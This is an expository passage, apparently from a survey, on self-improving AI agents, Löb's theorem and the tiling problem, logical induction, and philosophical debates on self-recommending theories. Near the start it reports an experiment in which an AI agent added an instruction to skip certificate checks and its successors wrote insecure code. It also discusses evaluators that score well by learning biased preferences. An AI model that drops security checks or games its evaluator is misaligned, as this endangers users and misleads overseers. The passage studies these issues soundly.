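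An agent can also learn unsafe behavior from an outside benchmark. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave a hyperagent benchmark tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

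*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the evaluators improve as well. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves 10 of 20 tasks, but whose descendants solve 10 of 80, gets 20%. One that solves 6 of 20, and whose descendants solve 50 of 80, gets 56%. This rewards an agent for having capable descendants, whether or not they resemble it.

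In the Red Queen system, an evaluator stays fixed for a period while it judges the other agents. A rival can then replace it only by scoring higher on a separate set of examples, such as past decisions to accept or reject papers. If each measured score is within $\eta$ of the true one, the new evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the old one on those examples, or 4 percentage points worse if $\eta$ is 2 points. The system also discards scores that depended on the old evaluator, so it doesn't mix two standards.

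On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, this system solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator. This is good evidence that changing the evaluator can help, because the result was measured by tests outside the loop. Paper writing has no such test. Its evaluator learns from past decisions about papers, and if the people who made them preferred fashionable topics, it can score well by learning the same preference.

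Another AI could check the evaluator, but then someone would have to check that AI. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no finite chain of supervisors solves this, because the last one always lacks a supervisor. The argument assumes that every supervisor can modify itself. A fixed set of human decisions can't modify itself, so it won't drift, but any mistakes in it will stay until someone outside the loop corrects them.

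## Agents that must trust their successors, and Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher may have to rely on proofs that the new searcher has not found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this difficulty in a simpler kind of agent in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released as a draft in June 2013. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next (abstract, in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles*, 2013).

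Suppose an agent wants to keep a collection of paintings safe. It reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which T also proves to serve the goal. The agent can build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. In general, the agent cannot prove that building this successor serves the goal, even though the successor would reason exactly as it does.

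### Why an agent might insist on proof

An agent could test its successors instead of relying on proofs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, objects that testing leaves a separate chance of disaster at every self-modification. If each change has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the goals survive 100 changes only about 37% of the time. Proofs add no such risk if their axioms are true. The axioms might be false, but the agent takes that risk only once, however many changes it makes.

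Yudkowsky grants that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compares it to a theoretical machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That machine is a long way from a working chess program, but someone who couldn't describe even the machine would be confused about chess. A critic in the discussion of the draft replies that there may be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, including the Chinese economy, so work on any one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answers that a formal model at least lets people state exactly what it can't do. This is a good reason to start with a formal model, but the critic's objection holds unless agents that don't use proofs have the same problem.

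The parent also needs a proof general enough to cover actions it has not thought of. If it could predict everything its successor would do, it could check each action separately. But then it would already have done the successor's thinking, and a successor is most useful when it can work out things that its parent can't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on *Vingean reflection*, which is reasoning about the behaviour of a more intelligent agent without being able to predict its particular actions. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't write convincing characters much smarter than themselves. *Embedded Agency* treats trust in a more intelligent successor as a harder version of the tiling problem, and adds that malice is not the only worry.

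### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". If T includes ordinary arithmetic, it can express this statement, because proofs are finite strings of symbols and numbers can encode them. Three facts about □ then hold for all statements φ and ψ:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check any particular proof.
2. T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ gives a proof of ψ.
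3. T proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only means that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed otherwise. By *Löb's theorem*,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where the symbol ⊢ means "proves". T can therefore prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it already proves φ.

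The proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can print its own code. T proves each line below.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Construction of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 1, facts 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 2, fact 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Fact 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 |
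| 6 | □φ → φ | The theorem's assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8, fact 1 |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

The argument works for any sentence φ. If φ is "0 = 1", the assumption in line 6 means that T proves no contradiction, and line 10 is a contradiction. So a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

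### Where the parent's argument breaks

Let *G(b)* mean that action *b* serves the goal of keeping the paintings safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. If the successor takes action *b*, then □*G(b)*, because its code lets it act only on proofs in T. (Doing nothing is covered too, since T proves that it serves the goal.)
2. For every action *b*, □*G(b)* → *G(b)*.
3. So whatever action the successor takes serves the goal.
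4. So building the successor serves the goal.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code, and lines 3 and 4 follow from the first two. Line 2 is the problem, because if T proved it, T would prove □*G(b)* → *G(b)* for each action *b* separately, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove *G(b)* for each action. The parent would approve any action, even burning down the gallery, so a trustworthy theory can't prove line 2. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

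The parent can still certify a successor whose options it has checked itself. If T proves that dusting the frames and closing the shutters serve the goal, the parent can safely build a machine that does only those two things. The problem arises when the successor might find a treatment for mould that the parent has never considered. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* therefore describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

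People who use T may well believe that its theorems are true, and they may be right. But that belief is an extra assumption, which they can't derive within T.

Fallenstein and Soares reach the obstacle through a slightly different design. A clever but not fully trusted *suggester* proposes an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a *fallback*, such as doing nothing. A *verifier* checks the proof, and the agent takes the fallback if the check fails. An outside observer can easily see that this design does at least as well as the fallback if the theory behind the proofs is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The agent can't repeat that argument about a successor that uses the same theory. If it could, Löb's theorem would also let it prove that no action was worse than the successor's fallback.

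### Three generations of weaker theories

The simplest solution is for the parent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each theory after T₀ assumes the soundness of the previous theory rather than its own.

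| Agent | Theory | Theory it can vouch for | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₂ | T₁ | Child |
| Child | T₁ | T₀ | Grandchild |
| Grandchild | T₀ | None in this series | None in this series |

The grandchild repairs the gallery roof if T₀ proves that the repair serves the goal. The child knows this from the grandchild's code, and T₁ contains the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₁ therefore proves that whatever the grandchild does will serve the goal, and that building the grandchild will too.

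The child now has at least two acceptable options, since it could also repair the roof itself. The parent doesn't know which it will choose, but either way the child will have a proof in T₁. T₂ contains the assumption that what T₁ proves is true, so the parent approves the child.

The grandchild has no successor of this kind. To approve a great-grandchild that used T₀, it would have to prove in T₀ that T₀ is reliable, which brings back the original obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting with T₇ could justify only seven rewrites. Starting higher only postpones the end. In their model, remaining unchanged is also a choice of successor, so an agent that started with T₃₆₀₀ and had to justify every second of its continued operation in this way would run out after an hour.

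The successors are also not quite copies. T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent and T₀ doesn't, so the grandchild can't prove everything the child could. The goal and the rule for acting survive, but the theory gets weaker with each generation. On a strict reading, this fails the persistence criterion at the first generation.

### A decline that never reaches the bottom

The numbers 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ and so on get smaller forever without falling to 1, and theories can get weaker forever in a similar way. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the tiling paper contains two constructions of an infinite series of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

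Fallenstein and Soares use a result of this kind that Fallenstein proved in 2013. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next is reliable about statements that a computer-checkable property holds at every step. "At no step does the AI destroy the world" can have this form, but "The AI will one day cure malaria" can't as it stands, because no finite number of checks would refute it.

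This restriction is less limiting than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent with discounted utility can put its comparisons in the required form. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total. The agent can therefore replace a claim about an infinite future with a list of claims about finite stretches of it, each with a known margin for what comes later. This works only if the discounts and utilities are computable.

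*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts the proof to environments that can be represented by a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The agent must still prove some basic facts about its environment before it can approve a successor, and it may be unable to prove them in a real environment.

Even in an infinite sequence of successors, the agent never certifies an exact copy of itself. Each theory proves that the next one is consistent, which the next one, being consistent, can't prove about itself. So every successor lacks at least one theorem that its parent had.

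### Giving the successor less to do

The parent could instead limit what the successor may do. If the successor must send its parent a complete proof before each action, the parent can check the proof line by line. The parent then has its own proof in T that the action serves the goal, without having to assume that T is reliable in general. But the parent has to stay around and check every proof, however long.

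*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* develops a related idea in which the second agent may think but not act. Approving a judgement that a particular action is justified is easier than giving general permission to act. For a self-modifying machine, the paper suggests limiting which parts of the source code it may rewrite. A commenter on the LessWrong post *seeking collaborators* similarly asks whether researchers could assume a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, with enough room below it for the AI to become very powerful.

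This seems the most practical of the proposals. It resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, which lets agents edit their own code but not the procedure that selects them. The proposal does not explain how an agent could approve changes to the fixed part.

Another option is to change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem needed only the three facts about □ and the self-referential sentence ψ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions, so they become inconsistent once they allow sentences like ψ. In a logic of knowledge, for example, □φ means the agent knows φ, and □φ → φ is normally an axiom because nobody can know something false. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows everything, including contradictions.

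The paper offers two logics that avoid this and argues that they still give a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to give up either one of the three conditions or self-referential sentences. That may suit a model of how people reason, but it is less helpful to an agent whose successor uses ordinary mathematical proofs, because the three conditions hold for those proofs whether or not the agent's logic of belief includes them.

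### An agent that always leaves it until later

Moser and colleagues describe research on the obstacle as a search for agents that can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative. The proof-based parent is too conservative. An agent that fully trusts its successors has the opposite problem, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with an example involving a button.

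In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants someone to press a button at some point but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that there is no harm in waiting now. The agent waits, repeats the same reasoning at every later step, and never presses the button.

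In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action and is worth 1. The agent may wait only if it proves that waiting is worth at least 1. If it assumes that its own theory is reliable, it can prove this at every step.

By Löb's theorem, such a theory is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including absurd ones. But the informal argument about the button relies only on the agent's trust in its later self, and Fallenstein and Soares mention two earlier papers, one by Yudkowsky and one by Fallenstein, that use versions of this argument against different attempts to avoid the obstacle. One of these attempts replaces proofs with probabilities. This partly answers the critic who doubted that a problem about formal proofs would matter elsewhere.

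An agent that uses ZFC presses the button as a fallback, because it can't prove that its later self is reliable and so can't prove that waiting is acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox. The same obstacle would stop the agent from delaying the press by one step even when the delay was harmless.

This problem resembles the circular definition that left Plato's status open. Let *V* be the value of facing the button. If the agent always waits, *V* equals the value of facing the button at the next step, which is also *V*. Any number satisfies *V* = *V*. If the agent assumes that *V* is 1, waiting looks fine, and nothing it sees later will prove it wrong.

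Discounting future rewards removes the ambiguity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always waiting satisfies *V* = 0.9*V*, so it must be 0. Pressing the button now is worth 1, so the agent presses it.

However, discounting makes a long enough finite future almost as good as an endless one. A participant in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, asks whether a wonderful civilisation that existed for some length of time and then died could be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, 44 steps would be enough, because they contain 99% of the value. A factor closer to 1 makes the period longer, but it is still finite. Someone who thinks that no finite period comes close to an endless future can't accept this kind of utility function, and so needs another way to stop the agent from waiting forever.

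According to another comment in the discussion, people can build agents that do press the button, but these agents lack a desirable kind of trust in their successors. The comment lists reflective oracles among the approaches that fail the test. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers randomly when any definite answer would contradict itself.

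### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents seldom prove anything about the world, so it matters whether the obstacle also affects agents that reason probabilistically. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that it doesn't. They add that Armstrong didn't use this to give a positive tiling result, and they sketch such results for agents that maximise expected utility.

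Reading □φ as "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 90%" shows where the proof of Löb's theorem might fail. Suppose the agent gives exactly 90% to both φ and φ → ψ. The laws of probability then guarantee only that ψ is at least 80% likely. So the second fact about □ no longer holds, and lines 2 and 3 of the proof no longer follow.

But trust isn't justified just because a proof of its impossibility fails. Yudkowsky raises the further difficulty that probabilistic reasoning isn't *monotonic*. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so a verifier can accept one from an untrusted source, but new information can undermine a probabilistic argument. A suggester could truthfully report that a varnish protected 95 of the last 100 paintings it was used on, and leave out that it destroyed all five watercolours among them. If the next painting is a watercolour, the verifier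 could check every figure in the report and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Another problem is that agents with limited computing power can't find the best possible successor, so they need some other standard for accepting one. Yudkowsky considers accepting any successor that is good enough to be too weak a standard, and says that Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs is underspecified. The 2013 paper doesn't even partly solve either problem.

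### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives the best-developed account of probabilistic self-trust. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a separate deductive process slowly proves more statements. The paper defines it through a betting market, where its probability for a statement is the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any efficiently computable trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

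If such an algorithm can foresee a change in its own beliefs, it must already have made that change. If it expected a share priced at 0.4 today to cost 0.7 tomorrow, a trader could buy today, sell tomorrow, and make unlimited profits by repeating this. In the long run, therefore, the inductor's current beliefs match its current predictions of its later beliefs.

Self-trust requires more than this. One might want the inductor to satisfy

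$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \ge p,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n$ gives its probabilities on day *n* and *f(n)* is a later day. In other words, on learning that it will later consider φ more than 80% likely, it should consider φ at least 80% likely now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors don't satisfy this condition, and that it isn't quite desirable anyway.

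A version of the liar paradox shows why. Let λ be the sentence "on day *f(n)*, the inductor gives this sentence a probability of at most 0.5". If the inductor learns that it will give λ more than 0.5, it can conclude that λ is false. It should then give λ a probability of 0, so deferring to its later self by giving λ 0.5 or more would be a mistake.

The Self-Trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues (Theorem 4.12.4) avoids this by blurring the condition:

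$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big[\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big] \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n\cdot \mathbb{E}_n\Big[\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, and $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. The symbol $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall of the left side below the right shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The day *f(n)* must always be later than day *n*, and *f(n)* must be computable in time polynomial in *f(n)*. An efficient algorithm must also be able to list the sentences $\varphi_n$, the rational probabilities $p_n$ and the positive rational margins $\delta_n$.

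The blurring is the work of Ind, which replaces a yes-or-no condition with a graded one:

$$\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta}(x > y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le y \\ (x-y)/\delta & \text{if } y < x \le y + \delta \\ 1 & \text{if } x > y + \delta. \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, a later probability of 0.79 gets a weight of 0, 0.81 gets 0.2, and 0.9 gets 1. The theorem then means roughly that the inductor's present probability for φ, averaged with these weights, is at least 0.8 in the long run. The liar sentence λ does not contradict this, because the inductor expects its later probability for λ to exceed 0.5 by so little, if at all, that the case gets almost no weight.

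This improves on the proof-based parent, which could trust only statements it had already proved. The inductor can defer to conclusions it has not yet reached. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that its deductive process is sound. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, it trusts that process only in a weaker, finitary sense.

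Turning the theorem into a tiling agent is still hard. The guarantee holds in the long run and doesn't limit the shortfall on any particular day, but an agent has to decide on a particular day whether to build a successor. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same inductor, so an agent that wants to replace its learning algorithm with a better one gets no assurance about the replacement.

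Making decisions adds a further problem because an agent compares the expected results of several actions but takes only one. Bets on what the other actions would have done never pay out, so no trader can profit by correcting the inductor's beliefs about them. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that opening a window would ruin a fresco. It never opens the window, so the mistake can last forever, and it may trust a later self that makes the same mistake. The survival agent had a similar problem when it stopped trying an action that had once deleted its code. Occasional random actions would help, but as before, the agent has a reason to stop taking them.

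### Wanting a copy without being able to certify it

The argument for goal preservation depends on an agent being able to tell that a successor with its values would serve those values. If the book lover accepts only proofs in T, it can't establish this about a successor that uses T, even when the successor is identical to it and would in fact serve those values. So it may have good reason to want its framework to continue and still be unable to approve a copy of itself.

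The same difficulty arises when an agent leaves itself unchanged. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't formally trust its own reasoning should believe that its continued existence is valuable. Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in Gödel machines, which can't formally trust an identical machine. Such a machine also has difficulty proving that a rewrite is strictly better than making no change, because it can't rule out that its current theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might by luck approve the best possible policy.

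The survival agent avoids this problem because it only compares strings. It is therefore much easier for an agent to certify that its framework persists than to certify that the persistence does any good.

If the agent's own theory proved itself sound, that proof would be less useful than a man's word for his own honesty, to use Reid's comparison. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true, while an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own soundness. An agent that found such a proof would therefore have reason to stop trusting its theory.

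## Theories of rational choice and belief that recommend themselves

A consistent formal theory covered by Löb's theorem can't prove its own soundness, but a method for estimating probabilities or a theory about how to make decisions can rate itself highly without contradiction. Philosophers disagree about how much such a rating is worth. David Lewis argued that we can't go on trusting a method of forming beliefs if it rates a rival above itself. Derek Parfit argued that a theory of rational action can be true even if it implies that we should replace it.

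### When a method rates itself

An *inductive method* is a rule that takes a hypothesis and some evidence and returns a degree of belief. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, starts from the problem of choosing one. We would like the most accurate method, but to identify it we would already have to know the facts we want to estimate. The best we can do is pick the method with the highest estimated accuracy, and we need an inductive method to make that estimate. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader who wants to use the rankings to choose a magazine must first decide which magazine's ranking to trust.

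Let $E_C(A(C') \mid e)$ be the estimate that method $C$ gives of the accuracy of method $C'$ on evidence $e$. Lewis calls $C$ *immodest* if

$$E_C(A(C) \mid e) \;\ge\; E_C(A(C') \mid e) \quad \text{for every rival } C'.$$

Suppose you rely on a method $C$ for all your estimates and want to be as accurate as possible, but by $C$'s estimate a rival $D$ is more accurate. If you trust $C$, you should switch to $D$. If by $D$'s estimate some other method is more accurate still, you should switch again. You can stop only at an immodest method, one that is at least as accurate as any other by its own estimate. Lewis therefore calls immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust".

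An immodest method, meaning one that recommends itself, isn't necessarily trustworthy. Lewis cites the philosopher Stephen Barker's example of a fortune-teller who sees in her crystal ball that crystal-gazing is reliable. An immodest method deserves more trust than a modest one, but choosing among immodest methods requires other grounds.

To find out how many methods pass, Lewis turned to a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose that things come in $k$ kinds and that we have seen $s$ of them, of which $s_i$ belong to kind $i$. The method with parameter λ gives the next thing a probability of

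$$\frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

of belonging to kind $i$, as if we had also seen λ imaginary things divided equally among the kinds. If marbles are either red or blue and the first one is red, the method with λ = 2 makes the next one 2/3 likely to be red. The method with λ = 0 makes it certain.

Lewis measured accuracy by the average squared error of a method's estimates and concluded that exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any given evidence. Unfortunately, it is sometimes λ = 0. This happens when there is no evidence, or when everything seen so far is of one kind. With no evidence and $N$ things in the universe, Lewis's equation for the value that a method recommends simplifies to

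$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda (N-1)}{N + \lambda}.$$

If $N$ is 16, the method with λ = 8 recommends λ = 5, which recommends about 3.6, which recommends about 2.7, and so on towards 0. Each switch looks like an improvement by the method in use at the time, but the series leads towards being certain, before seeing any marbles, that they are all the same colour.

Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and proposed changing the measure of accuracy, adding that the chance to escape the problem was itself a rather good reason to reject the old measure. A judgement about which methods are reasonable thus corrects the standard by which methods rate themselves. (Philosophers call this kind of mutual adjustment between principles and judgements *reflective equilibrium*.)

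### Spielman's criticism

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in his equations, and that correcting it makes all of Carnap's admissible methods immodest, so the criterion "is of no value". Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, presents this correction as a remedy. A method's estimate of accuracy on evidence $e$ should disregard how accurate methods would be in circumstances that $e$ rules out. Spielman had proved that each of Carnap's methods then gives itself a higher estimated accuracy than any of the others, on any evidence. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971, but thought it would still leave only λ = 0 for someone with no evidence.

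A single estimate shows why we might expect most methods to approve of themselves. Suppose that a method gives a 70% probability that the next marble is red. Using that probability, we can work out the expected error of reporting various numbers, where the truth counts as 1 if the marble is red and 0 if it isn't:

| Reported probability of red | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
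| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a method assigns a claim a probability of 0.7. Calculated from that probability, the expected squared error is lowest for a report of 0.7, so the method recommends itself. If we use absolute error instead, the expected error is lowest for a report of 1, so the method recommends an overconfident rival. Whether a method is immodest, meaning that it recommends itself, therefore depends on how we measure accuracy, and the method doesn't determine which measure to use.

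Spielman's verdict of "no value" seems right for Lewis's original purpose, which was to choose one of Carnap's methods. As Lewis himself had said, a test that all the candidates pass can't be used to choose among them. But the verdict is too strong, because the test can still exclude methods from outside Carnap's family.

### A method that trusts itself because it has always failed

The problem of induction goes back to David Hume. Wesley Salmon introduces it by asking how we acquire knowledge of things we haven't observed. Unlike most people, who expect observed regularities to continue, a *counter-inductivist* expects them to reverse.

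A counter-inductivist predicts every evening for 1,000 days that the sun won't rise the next morning, and she is wrong every time. When her friends ask why she keeps using the method, she answers that it has always failed, so it is about to succeed. Her friends' method has always been right, so she expects it to fail. Given the same record, she and her friends each rate their own method higher.

Her answer is no more circular than theirs, because they are using induction if they defend ordinary induction by pointing out that it has worked so far. The fact that a method recommends itself is therefore not enough to show that it deserves trust.

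If her method had been right 1,000 times, she would expect it to fail next, so she can approve of it only while it does badly. Her friends, by contrast, would lose confidence in their method after a long run of failures. This seems to count in their favour only if one already thinks that past success is a good sign. Carnap's methods exclude her for a similar reason. They make ordinary induction a requirement, since estimates must move towards the observed frequencies as evidence accumulates.

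### Newcomb's problem

Decision theories can fail to recommend themselves too. The best-known example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if they predicted you would take both.

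| Choice | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

People who take one box do far better on average. But according to *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes, you should take both, because the money is already in place and your choice can't move it. If $q$ is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $q$ × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

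Suppose a causal decision theorist can rewrite their own decision rule the day before the predictor examines them. Becoming someone who takes one box in this problem will cause the predictor to expect that, which raises their average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. They should make the change and be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does not apply here, because the predictor responds to how they have modified themselves.

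The change applies only to predictions made after it, so causal decision theory doesn't recommend taking one box as a general principle. Suppose one predictor examines the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and another predictor examines it on Wednesday. The rewrite can affect Wednesday's prediction but not Monday's. The agent would therefore write a rule for itself that takes one box from the Wednesday predictor and both boxes from the Monday predictor.

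Causal decision theory therefore ranks below another decision rule by its own standard. If Lewis's requirement for inductive methods also applied to decision theories, nobody could stably trust causal decision theory.

### A theory that recommends its own replacement

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains why a recommendation of this kind need not count against a theory. He discusses the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. A theory is *indirectly self-defeating* for someone if trying to achieve the aims it gives them makes them achieve those aims less well. Parfit focuses on people who always do the best they can for themselves but whose disposition has bad effects, and sets aside people who follow the theory badly, such as a thief who keeps getting caught.

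In one case, your car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver would take you home if they believed you would reward them, but you can't lie convincingly, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you were home, paying would be worse for you, so the driver doesn't believe your promise and leaves you there. You would have been better off if you had been trustworthy.

In another case, which involves no prediction, Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she collapses and becomes depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared less about her books. Her work would then bore her, and she would be even less happy than she is now.

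Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory does not condemn itself in Kate's case, because it gives her the aim of having a good life, not of being purely self-interested. It implies that she should keep whatever motives best achieve this aim, and if she follows it, she gets the better life. Similarly, a causal decision theorist who becomes a one-boxer before the prediction has followed causal decision theory and gets the million 99% of the time.

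The Self-interest Theory might even imply that everyone should stop believing it, which would make it what Parfit calls *self-effacing*. For instance, if cheap lie detectors made deception impossible, people might do better by sincerely believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. Parfit denies that this would make the theory false, because a theory can be true, or the best available, even if no one believes it.

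### The robbery

Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even when it is irrational to act on it. His example draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into your house and orders you to open the safe where you keep your gold. He will start shooting your children unless he has the gold in five minutes, and the police are fifteen minutes away. If you give him the gold, he may still kill all of you so that nobody can report his car. You have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. You drink it, reel about the room, and tell him that you love your children, so he should please kill them. Threats no longer work on you, and the robber's best option is to flee.

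Taking the drug is rational, but what you then do under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". You can't avoid acting irrationally at some point, because not taking the drug would also be irrational. A causal decision theorist can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way. It is rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but irrational to leave the $1,000 behind afterwards.

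Parfit also offers a more general argument. The Self-interest Theory may imply that you should make yourself believe that it is rational to keep promises at a cost to yourself, but this gives the belief no support. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, the fact that it implies you should hold the belief is no evidence that the belief is true.

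This argument also undermines theories that recommend themselves. If such a theory is false, its recommendation is not evidence, and we can't assume it is true without begging the question. So self-recommendation adds nothing to the case for a theory of choice.

### Gauthier's last act as an egoist

David Gauthier (1983) draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, he considers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each show heads or tails. If both show heads, they win $2 each, and if both show tails, they win $1 each. If they differ, the player who shows tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. Each player does better by showing tails, whatever the other does, so two egoists win $1 each when they could have won $2 each.

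Gauthier grants that this doesn't yet show that egoism defeats itself. Each egoist can say that they made the best choice available and that the other player's choice was the problem. But an egoist's way of choosing also affects what other people choose. A *conditional cooperator* shows heads to players they expect to show heads, and tails to everyone else. Two conditional cooperators who recognise each other win $2 each, while an egoist they recognise wins only $1.

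The advantage depends on how well people can read one another. Suppose your opponent is a conditional cooperator who reads you correctly with probability $r$, and you can't tell when they have misread you. As a conditional cooperator, you win $2r - 3(1-r)$ dollars on average, because an opponent who mistakes you for an egoist shows tails while you show heads. As an egoist, you win $r + 3(1-r)$. Cooperation is better once $r$ exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. At 95%, a conditional cooperator averages $1.75 and an egoist $1.10. Gauthier accepts that how well people can actually read one another is an empirical matter, but expects would-be cooperators to work on improving this ability.

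An egoist has an egoistic reason to become a conditional cooperator, and Gauthier calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist". He defines egoism as the unconditional disposition to choose whichever action maximises one's own value, so anyone who gives up that disposition has stopped being an egoist, whatever their reason. This is his reply to the objection that egoism isn't self-defeating if it contains the means of its own reform. Parfit, by contrast, identifies the Self-interest Theory by its aim, which stays the same when the disposition changes. He and Gauthier therefore disagree partly about what counts as the same theory.

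Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes Gauthier's position as follows: a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for you, and an action is rational if it comes from such a disposition. On this view, someone who became a one-boxer at the right time acts rationally when they leave the $1,000.

### A bomb, a coconut and the timing of a disposition

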